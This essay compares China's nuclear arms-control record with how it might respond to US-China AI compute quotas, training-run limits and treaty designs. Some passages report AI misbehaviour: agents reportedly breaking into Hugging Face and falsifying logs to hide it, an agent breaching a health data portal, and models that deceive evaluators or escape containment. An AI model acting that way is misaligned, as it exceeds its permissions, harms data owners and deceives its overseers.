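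American leaders often talk as if only winning matters. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit, "Whoever wins SI wins." "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's new name for AI. If Beijing agreed with him, it would reject any quota that kept it in second place, however generous.

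Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), which calls their view "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". A country doesn't need more power stations than its rival to benefit from them, so people who hold this view could probably tolerate second place, but they would mind a cap on China's growth much more.

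A compute gap could also make a small nuclear arsenal less safe. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University argues that AI may help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Qi adds that the weaker side could then have to choose between using its weapons and losing them. China protects its missiles by hiding them, so a large American lead in AI might threaten them even if the number of American warheads never changed. This gives China a reason to refuse a quota that fixes the lead at 10 to 1, unless it expects an even bigger lead without one.

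### Chips that also run the economy

China gave up no economic growth by having few warheads, and it saved money when it closed its fissile material plants in the 1980s. Compute is different because the same data centre can help design drugs and train hacking tools. A fissile material cutoff would leave civilian reactors running, but a compute cap would be much harder to confine to military uses, so much of the burden would fall on Chinese companies.

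This also makes the bargain China asks for in nuclear talks, where the stronger side cuts first, less valuable to it in talks on compute. China would be safer if the United States scrapped 2,000 warheads, because fewer could strike its missiles, but Chinese factories and hospitals wouldn't gain any computing power if the United States switched off a million chips. Beijing would therefore care about the number of chips its quota allowed as well as the ratio between the two countries' quotas.

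Chinese officials frame AI as a matter of development too. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Foreign Ministry published in October 2023, says countries of every size should have equal rights to develop and use AI. On 13 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi urged China and the United States to cooperate on AI and objected to treating technology too readily as a security matter (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)). Three days later, when asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

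"Equal rights" could mean equal permission or equal amounts. A worldwide ban on new data centres would give every country the same permission, although it would leave the United States far ahead. A treaty that assigned China 9 percent would provide neither kind of equality, and any Chinese diplomat who signed it would have to explain the conflict with the 2023 text.

### A gap that Washington helps to maintain

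China's nuclear arsenal was small largely because its leaders chose to keep it small, but they didn't choose to be short of advanced chips. American export controls account for part of the compute gap, so if China signed a quota based on present holdings, it would be endorsing a disadvantage that the United States had helped to create. China's patience with a small arsenal is therefore weaker evidence that it would accept a smaller compute quota.

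The US was still tightening its chip controls in late 2026. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. McGuire had pointed out that Chinese companies could legally train models on American cloud servers, which rules of this kind are meant to prevent. A new chip restriction took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)).

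U.S. export controls on chips give Washington something to trade. It can offer to sell China chips in return for accepting a smaller quota, an option it lacked in the nuclear case because it could never have offered China warheads in return for a freeze. If Washington lifted the controls as part of the agreement, China might get more compute than it would without one, even with a smaller share than the United States.

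Beijing may not value such an offer much. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could get under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Bessent was defending American policy, so he had a reason to play down Chinese demand. But if he is right, China is already giving up some compute in order to depend less on the United States later, and a quota that limited domestic chipmaking would threaten that goal.

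### China as one of the two big holders

China can defend staying out of nuclear arms control by pointing out that the United States and Russia have far more warheads and that Britain and France stay out too. The same arguments don't work for AI. According to The Economist, the United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power. If the countries with the most compute have special and primary responsibilities, China, which has the second most, is one of them, though it could still insist that the United States move first.

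China would also have more leverage. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could reach agreements without China because its arsenal was too small to upset them. A compute cap without China would leave out the only serious competitor to the United States, and American companies would be unlikely to accept it. Because its signature would be essential, China could hold out for a larger share, so it would probably negotiate more slowly and demand more than the nuclear record suggests, though it would not necessarily refuse.

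Unlike a mobile missile, a data centre doesn't have to be hidden to be useful, so inspectors could count its chips without putting China's survival at risk. But China would have other reasons for secrecy. If roughly a third of its compute came from smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, an honest declaration would help Washington find the smugglers. The Economist reports that some people in China also worry that sharing safety data is a ruse to get at the country's technical secrets.

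Chips also go out of date. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, but a chip that was excellent five years ago is poor value today. If every country stopped adding chips, the American advantage in compute would lose importance much faster than an advantage in plutonium would. This should make a short freeze easier for China to accept. But a limit on how much compute China may add each year would constrain it much sooner than a fissile material cutoff would, because its existing chips wouldn't stay useful for decades.

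### A danger that deterrence can't handle

An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm China even if an American company had built it. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an accidental launch, though a warhead can't copy itself as an AI system could. China can deter an American nuclear attack with its own weapons, but building its own AI systems wouldn't deter one that nobody controls. An agreement that made such an accident less likely could therefore be valuable to Beijing even if it gave China a smaller compute quota.

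In Gan's example, a follower would accept a much worse share if it thought racing was dangerous, so it matters a lot whether Chinese leaders think racing is dangerous.

Parts of the Chinese government appear to be concerned about losing control of advanced AI. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national cybersecurity standards committee, lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. On 1 September 2026, the cyberspace regulator also urged vigilance about advanced models getting around the controlled environments meant to contain them.

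The US broadcaster VOA cites reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both incidents involved American models, which gave Beijing a reason to want limits on the American side in particular.

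Other evidence suggests that the fear is not very strong. The Economist describes China's AI labs as comparatively lax on safety and says the documents DeepSeek published with its v4 model in April 2026 omitted safeguards common in American labs. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the magazine that Chinese officials voice concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". That is one American's opinion, and the article also suggests that Chinese labs may simply lack time and money for testing.

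Chinese developers were also speeding up. On 13 September the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion, and would spend 60 percent of it on its next model and on a system that could train itself. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the head of Shanghai AI Lab and engineers from ByteDance had just set out a five-stage path to systems that improve their own code. In a text published the same day as Z.ai's announcement, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main arena of rivalry between superpowers and also asked for global governance of its threats. Many officials presumably hold both views. Fear of losing control of AI makes China more likely to accept an agreement than the nuclear record suggests, but the effect looks modest so far.

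### Chips first, in Geneva

China's conduct on AI itself is the better test, though there is little of it so far. In 2024 the Biden administration sent senior security officials and technical experts to Geneva to discuss AI with China. The Economist, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

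If that account is accurate, China treated the Geneva talks about a shared danger as a favour to Washington and asked for something in return, much as it did when it broke off the nuclear consultations over Taiwan in the same year. American diplomats complained to The Economist about this habit, citing the climate talks that China ended in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

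The demand would also have required Washington to give up export controls, its main tool for slowing Chinese AI, just to start a discussion. But Washington could have met it alone, whereas most of China's demands in nuclear talks depend on Russia as well. The demand shows that Beijing already connected AI safety with the size of the compute gap, so it would probably bring up the controls again if a quota were proposed.

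### A principle accepted in one place and not another

Later in 2024 China declined to sign an international declaration on the military use of AI, which included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* gives several explanations from Tong Zhao. He said China was "extremely cautious about making specific commitments" that might limit it later, and wanted to delay joining international rules in protest at the chip controls. He added that it may also have feared pressure to reveal more about its nuclear command systems, disliked that a US ally was hosting the event, or wanted to avoid backing a text that Russia opposed.

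That November Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Since he accepted the principle within months of China's refusal, China probably objected to something else in the declaration or to joining its other signatories. The statement with Biden led to no inspections and no follow-up questions about command systems.

These events don't fit China's stated preference for broad forums very well. China turned down a text open to many countries, then made a similar promise in a meeting with the United States alone. As with the nuclear dialogue agreed in Shenzhen, the content of the commitment seems to have mattered more than the format. China gave up almost nothing by making the promise to Biden, since neither side is known to have wanted an AI to launch its missiles. The promise restricted how a technology could be used, like China's no-first-use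 pledge, and it left both countries free to build as much as they liked.

### Two ideas about slowing down

Just before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, The Economist reported that Chinese diplomats had floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. In late April, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI at an event in the US Capitol. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said.

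A pause for everyone would freeze China's weaker position, so a serious Chinese offer would be strong evidence that Beijing can accept a weaker position. But the article doesn't report who raised the idea, how long the pause would last or whether it would bind China as well as the United States. If only the United States paused, China could catch up. China's disarmament offers of 1963 and 1982 also sounded generous, but when China made them it had little reason to expect that they would be accepted.

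On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay with a similar proposal, urging leading labs to slow the development of their most powerful models. As Poe Zhao describes the plan, independent evaluators would work inside each lab with the same access as an employee, and checks would start when a model showed particular dangerous abilities. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would be much harder and would require cooperation with China.

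In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten its limits on chips and to crack down on distillation and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wrote that these measures, done well, could slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He attributed that effect to the controls, not to the proposed slowdown, but his readers in China had little reason to separate the two, since he presented them together.

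#### How Chinese engineers and officials reacted

Several Chinese engineers were scornful, according to Exame. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, had complained on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, that people still building their careers couldn't absorb a pause the way people who already had resources could. He thought a general pause would close the frontier before newer companies could compete. Lin Junyang, who used to lead research on Qwen, asked why he was being told to slow down just as his side was trying to speed up. Ronny He of MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, asked why Americans always got to define the game and then change the rules.

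Zhou Enlai made the same complaint about the test ban in 1963, though these critics probably didn't have him in mind. They were writing as individuals, and some had careers and companies at stake. The state tabloid Global Times went further in a commentary on 13 September, accusing Amodei of proposing a quiet AI cold war that would use technological barriers to extend the American lead and shut China out of global governance.

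The Foreign Ministry was more careful. When Reuters asked about the essay on 14 September, its spokesman said that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, who recounts the exchange, reads the reply as an answer to Amodei's framing rather than a position on pacing. The ministry neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and it seems not to have mentioned that Chinese diplomats had floated a pause of their own.

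These reactions are a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's argument. If China wanted American limits that it planned to evade, it should have been delighted to hear an American executive propose a slowdown that would begin with American labs, but none of the reactions in Exame's account shows delight. They also give little support to McGuire's forecast about pressure. Amodei had said publicly that the American lead could grow, which on McGuire's reasoning should make limits more attractive to Beijing, but the response was mostly resentment. A few days of posts and commentary can't settle whether McGuire is right, however, especially if the people posting still expected to catch up.

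Trump rejected a pause too, arguing that stopping could give China the advantage. So neither government had to say whether it would slow down if the other did.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Within a week of the Foreign Ministry's reply, Chinese and American officials were discussing AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

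Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said China had agreed to the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was ready to keep talking through this dialogue and again asked for a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations (Xinhua).

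The channel would let either side warn the other quickly about a serious incident, but public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital might qualify.

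A few months earlier, Qi had proposed a narrower use for a channel like this. The two sides would tell each other when an anomaly happened, which sector it affected, how sure they were about the source, whether somebody might be faking it, and what they had done to contain it. They wouldn't use the channel to settle blame.

None of this limits how much AI either country may build. Still, China agreed to it while the chip controls were in force, after reportedly refusing in 2024 even to discuss safety on those terms. That is the clearest change in its conduct on AI so far. China may have become more worried after the summer's incidents, or less aggrieved because Washington had allowed H200 sales since January. It may also have seen talks as a way to keep Trump friendly while conceding little. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, said after the Shenzhen summit that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging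 things out and keep talking".

Holding the first exchange inside trade consultations could make it easy to bring chip exports back into the discussion. This arrangement puts AI safety before the same officials who bargain over tariffs and soybeans. Those officials can offer compensation, which might help a compute deal, but the next trade dispute could also disrupt the safety talks.

McGuire thought these results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, VOA reports.

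#### The November round

Bessent raised expectations a little in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, saying he hoped the two countries would exchange good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News gave the date of the next round as 27 November. By early December neither government seems to have announced the outcome, or even that the round took place. A working meeting about testing methods might produce nothing worth publishing, so the silence doesn't prove that the dialogue failed, but there is no known result to count in its favour either.

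### The unwritten understanding on military AI

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, before Putin joined them for the three-way summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Frudd).

If both governments stand by that, it goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither put it in a written statement, according to a later VOA report. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two countries would guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Xi's remarks, as reported by Global Times, match the ministry's account.

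Xi may have expressed only a general wish to keep AI under human control, which Bessent took as a promise about weapons. Even if the American account is right, nobody has explained which actions count as major, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, or how either side would check that the other was complying.

Bessent separated the understanding from the race for better models. He said the United States "must stay ahead" and saw no conflict between that and keeping a human involved. Trump did speak of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety. The Chinese ministry's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. Both governments found it easiest to agree on a rule that wouldn't change anybody's share of compute, and the nuclear talks ended with a similar kind of agreement. The leaders expected to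 meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What China's statements are worth

In April 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The paper lists eleven items of encouraging evidence and argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

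Some Chinese statements on AI are strongly worded. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI also cites a 2024 Economist report that a meeting of the Communist Party's central committee listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety.

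Seven of the eleven items come from the government or the party. The other four involve Chinese scientists and scholars and the safety institute some of them lead. Yi Zeng has gone furthest by signing the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, but he signed as an individual.

None of the official statements accepts a limit on compute, let alone one lower than the American limit. They support rules, frameworks, cooperation and an international institution. A government could want all of these and still refuse to be held to a tenth of its rival's computing power. MIRI was collecting promising signals, so it had no reason to include discouraging ones. For example, it quotes the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative on building an international institution but leaves out the passage on equal rights to develop AI.

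China has long supported a fissile material cutoff without ever declaring a halt to production, so its public statements may be poor evidence of what it will do. Its statements on AI are newer and vaguer, and it can repeat them for a long time without giving up any chips.

Still, public commitments seem to have helped China's Foreign Ministry win its argument with the army over the test ban, and similar commitments on AI might help the Chinese officials who worry about it. If other governments rallied behind an AI agreement that China could plausibly call fair, China would find it awkward to disown its remarks about stop buttons and reckless competition.

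Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, all on MIRI's list, help lead China's AI safety institute and have said that superhuman AI could be deadly. They don't set chip policy, but their warnings give the government's advisers a reason to favour limits on safety grounds, separate from any wish to please Washington.

Rules that restrict Chinese companies would count for more than speeches. According to Poe Zhao, the safety framework that names self-improving and deceptive models is only guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, although regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind those services. No outside evaluator has the right to stay in a lab while it trains a model. If Beijing made its labs report dangerous incidents, as Triolo thinks the new channel requires, it would accept a burden at home before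 getting any American concession on chips.

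## Which kinds of compute quota the record favours

As far as public reports show, no government has offered China a compute quota. The White House fact sheet on Xi's September visit describes the new dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, as the visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was "leading China by a lot". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington could have made a private offer, but Trump's public statements make that unlikely.

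The predictions below are therefore about offers that nobody has made. They depend heavily on how Beijing expects to do without a deal. Unless stated otherwise, they assume it expects to hold or improve its position.

### Six ways to divide 100 and 10

Suppose the United States holds 100 units of compute and China holds 10. The example ignores chip ageing, so a unit installed today still counts in full five years later.

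| Quota | United States and China after five years | US to China | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares frozen at present holdings | 100 and 10 | 10 to 1 | A freeze on warheads |
| A common ceiling of 100 | 100 and anything up to 100 | 10 to 1 or less | A common limit on launchers |
| No new chips for either | 100 and 10 | 10 to 1 | The fissile material cutoff |
| 10 new units a year for each | 150 and 60 | 2.5 to 1 | None |
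| The United States cuts to 50, then both stop | 50 and 10 | 5 to 1 | China's offer of 1982 |
| A schedule that brings China to parity | 100 and 100 | 1 to 1 | China's demands for equal arsenals |

China would very probably refuse a treaty that assigned it 10 units of compute and the United States 100. It has refused even to discuss warhead limits while its arsenal is growing, and unequal quotas would also break its rule against discriminatory treaties. Confidence in this prediction is high, but would fall to moderate if Beijing expected to slip to 5 units for every American 100, because a freeze would then protect its position.

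A frozen share might also hurt China less than the ratio of total compute suggests. If China gave all 10 of its units to one lab while five American labs split their country's 100 evenly, each American lab would have only twice as much as the Chinese one. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place to match a leading American training run, and compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require parity either. It expects this concentration strategy to fail eventually because a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. A freeze would slow that growth. But Washington could pool its chips too, and the advantage seems too uncertain to persuade Beijing to sign.

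A ban on new chips would produce the same 10 to 1 ratio without writing unequal numbers into the agreement. China supports a fissile material cutoff that works this way, so it might well endorse a chip ban in principle, perhaps through the United Nations. It is much less likely to actually stop adding chips on a fixed date, because it is trying to expand its chip industry, whereas it had already closed its plutonium plants when it first backed the cutoff. Confidence is high that China would not stop adding chips under this rule, but only moderate that it would support the rule in speeches.

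#### Ceilings that leave room to grow

China would be most likely to accept a common ceiling of 100, because it could grow its compute tenfold while the United States would have to stop adding chips immediately. The closest precedents are the 1997 border agreement, which China signed, and the idea of a common limit of 700 launchers, which nobody has formally offered. Confidence is moderate because China might still object to declaring its chips and letting inspectors count them. Signing would also show little about whether China can tolerate a weaker position, since the ceiling wouldn't impose one.

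Washington might prefer a schedule that raised China's limit gradually. To reach 100 units in five years, the limit would have to rise by about 58 percent a year, from 10 to 16, 25, 40, 63 and 100. This is stricter than a common ceiling, though it sounds more generous, because the ceiling would let China reach 100 units in the first year and the schedule would allow only 16.

Beijing would probably prefer the ceiling unless the schedule came with chips it couldn't otherwise get. Under the schedule, it would need to add about 6 units in the first year and 37 in the last. It would also worry that Washington might stop halfway, because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Still, China would probably accept a credible route to parity (moderate confidence). The United States is the larger obstacle, since Zhao judged that Beijing could accept parity in warheads but Washington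 could not.

An equal allowance of 10 new units a year falls between these designs. The ratio would drop to 5.5 to 1 after one year, 2.5 to 1 after five and 1.8 to 1 after ten. It would never reach parity, because the United States would always have 90 more units.

If the treaty instead let each country grow by 10 percent a year, the United States would have 161 units after five years and China 16, and the ratio would stay at 10 to 1. Both rules treat the two countries equally on paper, but they lead to different ratios.

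China would gain from an equal allowance only if it could fill it. If it could make or buy just 2 units a year, it would have 20 after five years against 150, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If China thought it could get the chips, it would probably accept the rule, which would neither single it out nor stop it from gaining ground. Confidence in this prediction is low because the nuclear record contains no proposal of this kind.

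#### When the leader cuts first

If the United States cut to 50 units and both countries then stopped, the ratio would be 5 to 1. This arrangement comes closest to China's official principle that the strongest should disarm first, and to its 1982 offer. China made the terms of that offer stricter once the superpowers' arsenals began to shrink.

China would almost certainly welcome the American cut, but confidence that it would then stay at 10 units is low. The treaty could reduce the risk of a new Chinese demand by having China sign its own limit in advance, to take effect when inspectors confirmed the American cut. China would also gain more if the United States sold it some of the surplus. If China got 10 of the 50 surplus units, the United States would have 50 units and China 20, the same 2.5 to 1 ratio that an equal allowance would take five years to reach.

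### Limits on a single training run

Most detailed proposals for AI treaties limit the number of operations that anyone may use to train one model, rather than dividing compute between countries.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Further training of existing models could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Countries would keep their chips, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

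*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. Four would ban training above a set level: 10²⁴ in the institute's draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the level open.

According to the institute's draft, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table extends this calculation to two larger clusters, on the generous assumption that adding chips wastes no computing power.

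| Limit on one training run | Time for 100,000 H100-equivalents to reach it | Time for 10,000 to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3 hours | About 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 28 hours | About 12 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 4 months | Over 3 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ would bind the country with the larger cluster first. Its developers would reach the limit in a few months, while a rival with a tenth of the chips could keep making its runs bigger for years. The rule would be the same for both but, unusually, would favour the weaker side.

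But the leader would keep all its chips. With 100 units, it could still serve ten times as many customers as China and do ten times as many permitted training runs. If the agreement collapsed, it could start an enormous run almost at once. The United States kept a similar advantage under New START with its stored warheads.

#### A low limit and a high one

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would bind both countries immediately. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would ban a repeat of it. Models trained before the treaty could stay in use, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 above the limit by mid-2025. The country with the best old models would keep its advantage because nobody could train replacements on the same scale, much as old test data preserves an advantage under the nuclear test ban.

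China could try to catch up through better training methods. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. It would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, which would close this route to both China and the United States. According to the draft, however, the treaty would still give up the American technological lead.

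China would probably be willing to sign a limit near 10²⁷ with no research ban. Confidence in this is moderate and rests mainly on the test ban, which China signed even though it restricted the quality of its weapons. China might delay ratifying until the United States did. It would be much less likely to sign the institute's whole package unless its leaders came to share the authors' fear that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The authors write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

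A high limit would also be easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but might miss deliberately concealed ones with 10,000 to 100,000. A secret cluster of 10,000 could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ in less than two weeks but would need more than three years to exceed one of 10²⁷. Negotiators could therefore ask for less intrusive inspections under the higher limit, which should make that limit more attractive to a country as protective of its secrets as China.

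Counting national totals would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China. They estimate that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. If a large share of those were in China, a quota based on the declared number would have a badly wrong baseline.

#### What the draft treaty gives China

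Some of the institute's terms would suit Beijing well. The United States and China would be the first two members of the council that runs the treaty, and each would have a veto. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would need both countries' consent, so China could block an inspection on its own territory. That is more protection than it won in the test ban talks.

The draft would also presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would largely undo American export controls on finished chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous consent, so Washington could veto them. This would make it easier for China to buy chips but harder for it to become independent of foreign ones. China might not like that exchange, given the effort it is putting into its own chip industry.

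In return, China would have to accept inspectors permanently stationed at its large AI facilities. It would have 120 days to list the location and chip types of every cluster above the threshold. China has never been nearly that open about its nuclear programme, and this part of the draft might be harder for it to accept than the training limit.

### If China did the inspecting

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a scenario in which most inspections happen in the United States. They call it a plausible story, not a prediction. In their scenario, an American company working with the US government builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that Americans will use the system to develop a far more capable one, and it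 threatens war if they continue.

The two governments then sign a "mostly one-directional agreement", in which China checks that American AI development is moving slowly. China has so little compute that it faces few inspections. It might also get access to the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains.

China would very probably accept the arrangement in the story, which would mainly restrict the other side and would also pay China (high confidence). China readily backed Putin's offer to keep the New START limits, which didn't apply to China.

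The story is weak evidence of what China would do under a limit of its own. It also depends on a threat of war that Washington takes seriously, and Trump said publicly in September that others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. If the gap in compute closed, China would presumably have to open its own data centres too, and the agreement would become a much better test of how it behaves under a limit.

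### The H200 rule

The Trump administration's January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many Nvidia H200s as American customers do. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan.

The rule sets a ratio of 2 to 1, but only for new purchases of one chip, the H200. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and the United States adds 20 in a year, 4 of them H200s. China could buy 2, and if it added nothing else, the totals would be 120 and 12, still 10 to 1. If 10 of the 20 new American units were H200s, China could buy 5, and the ratio would fall to 8 to 1. The effect on the overall gap therefore depends on how quickly American companies move on to newer chips.

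Because Washington set this ratio alone, China didn't have to agree to anything, but it also got no promise. Washington can change the ratio whenever it likes, and it is unclear whether the export restrictions it added in November affected the H200.

Evidence of Beijing's response is thin and somewhat contradictory. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April, but Bessent said in November that they had placed few orders. Both accounts could be right if companies wanted the chips and the government discouraged them from buying, or if early orders fell through. If Bessent is right that China is holding back purchases to build up its own industry, it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a quota that limited Chinese factories, even if it allowed generous imports, though confidence in this conclusion is low.

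### Exit clauses and short terms

China would give up much less under a freeze that expires after a few years than under a permanent one. Suppose that without a deal, China's compute would grow from 10 units to 20 in five years while the United States stayed at 100. Under a five-year freeze, China could still make that gain, but five years later.

For a cap on training compute, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends something like a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, any member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. The notice period reflects how quickly a country outside the agreement might catch up, since the fastest construction of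 a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

The institute's draft is far stricter. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A country that leaves must remove or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under supervision. A country that signed with 10 units could therefore leave legally only by giving up almost all of them. The other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

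Beijing would probably find that intolerable if the treaty also froze its share. But the same clause would oblige the United States to give up its 100 units, so it would protect China against American withdrawal better than any nuclear treaty has. Under Finke's terms, the United States could give notice and start expanding again four months later with its lead intact. Although easy exit helps the weaker side escape a bad deal, it also makes the stronger side's promises less valuable.

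#### Preparing for the end of a freeze

Another problem with a short freeze is that both sides can spend it preparing for its end. Finke warns that AI developers would do this if they expected no renewal. If the treaty stopped China from installing chips but let it build factories, China could be in a much stronger position after five years. That prospect would make Beijing more willing to accept the freeze and Washington less willing to offer it.

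Negotiators could limit chip production as well. The institute's draft would let the council cap each year's output, allowing for replacements and modest growth, so that no country could build up the capacity to expand its compute suddenly. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include production caps. For China, a production cap would have many of the drawbacks of a freeze, because its factories would have to stop growing too.

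The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a temporary ratio can end. It held Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. By Finke's account, members could leave after about 14 years if they gave two years' notice, without having to explain why. Japan accepted its inferior position for a while but gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended at the first date its terms allowed.

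China's own record on temporary promises is mixed. It declared a moratorium on nuclear tests but refuses to declare one on producing fissile material. It seems willing to make revocable promises only when it has little immediate use for what it gives up, and it has plenty of use for new chips. A five-year term would make China more likely to accept a freeze at 10 to 1, but it would probably still refuse. Confidence is moderate because nobody has ever offered China a nuclear freeze with an end date.
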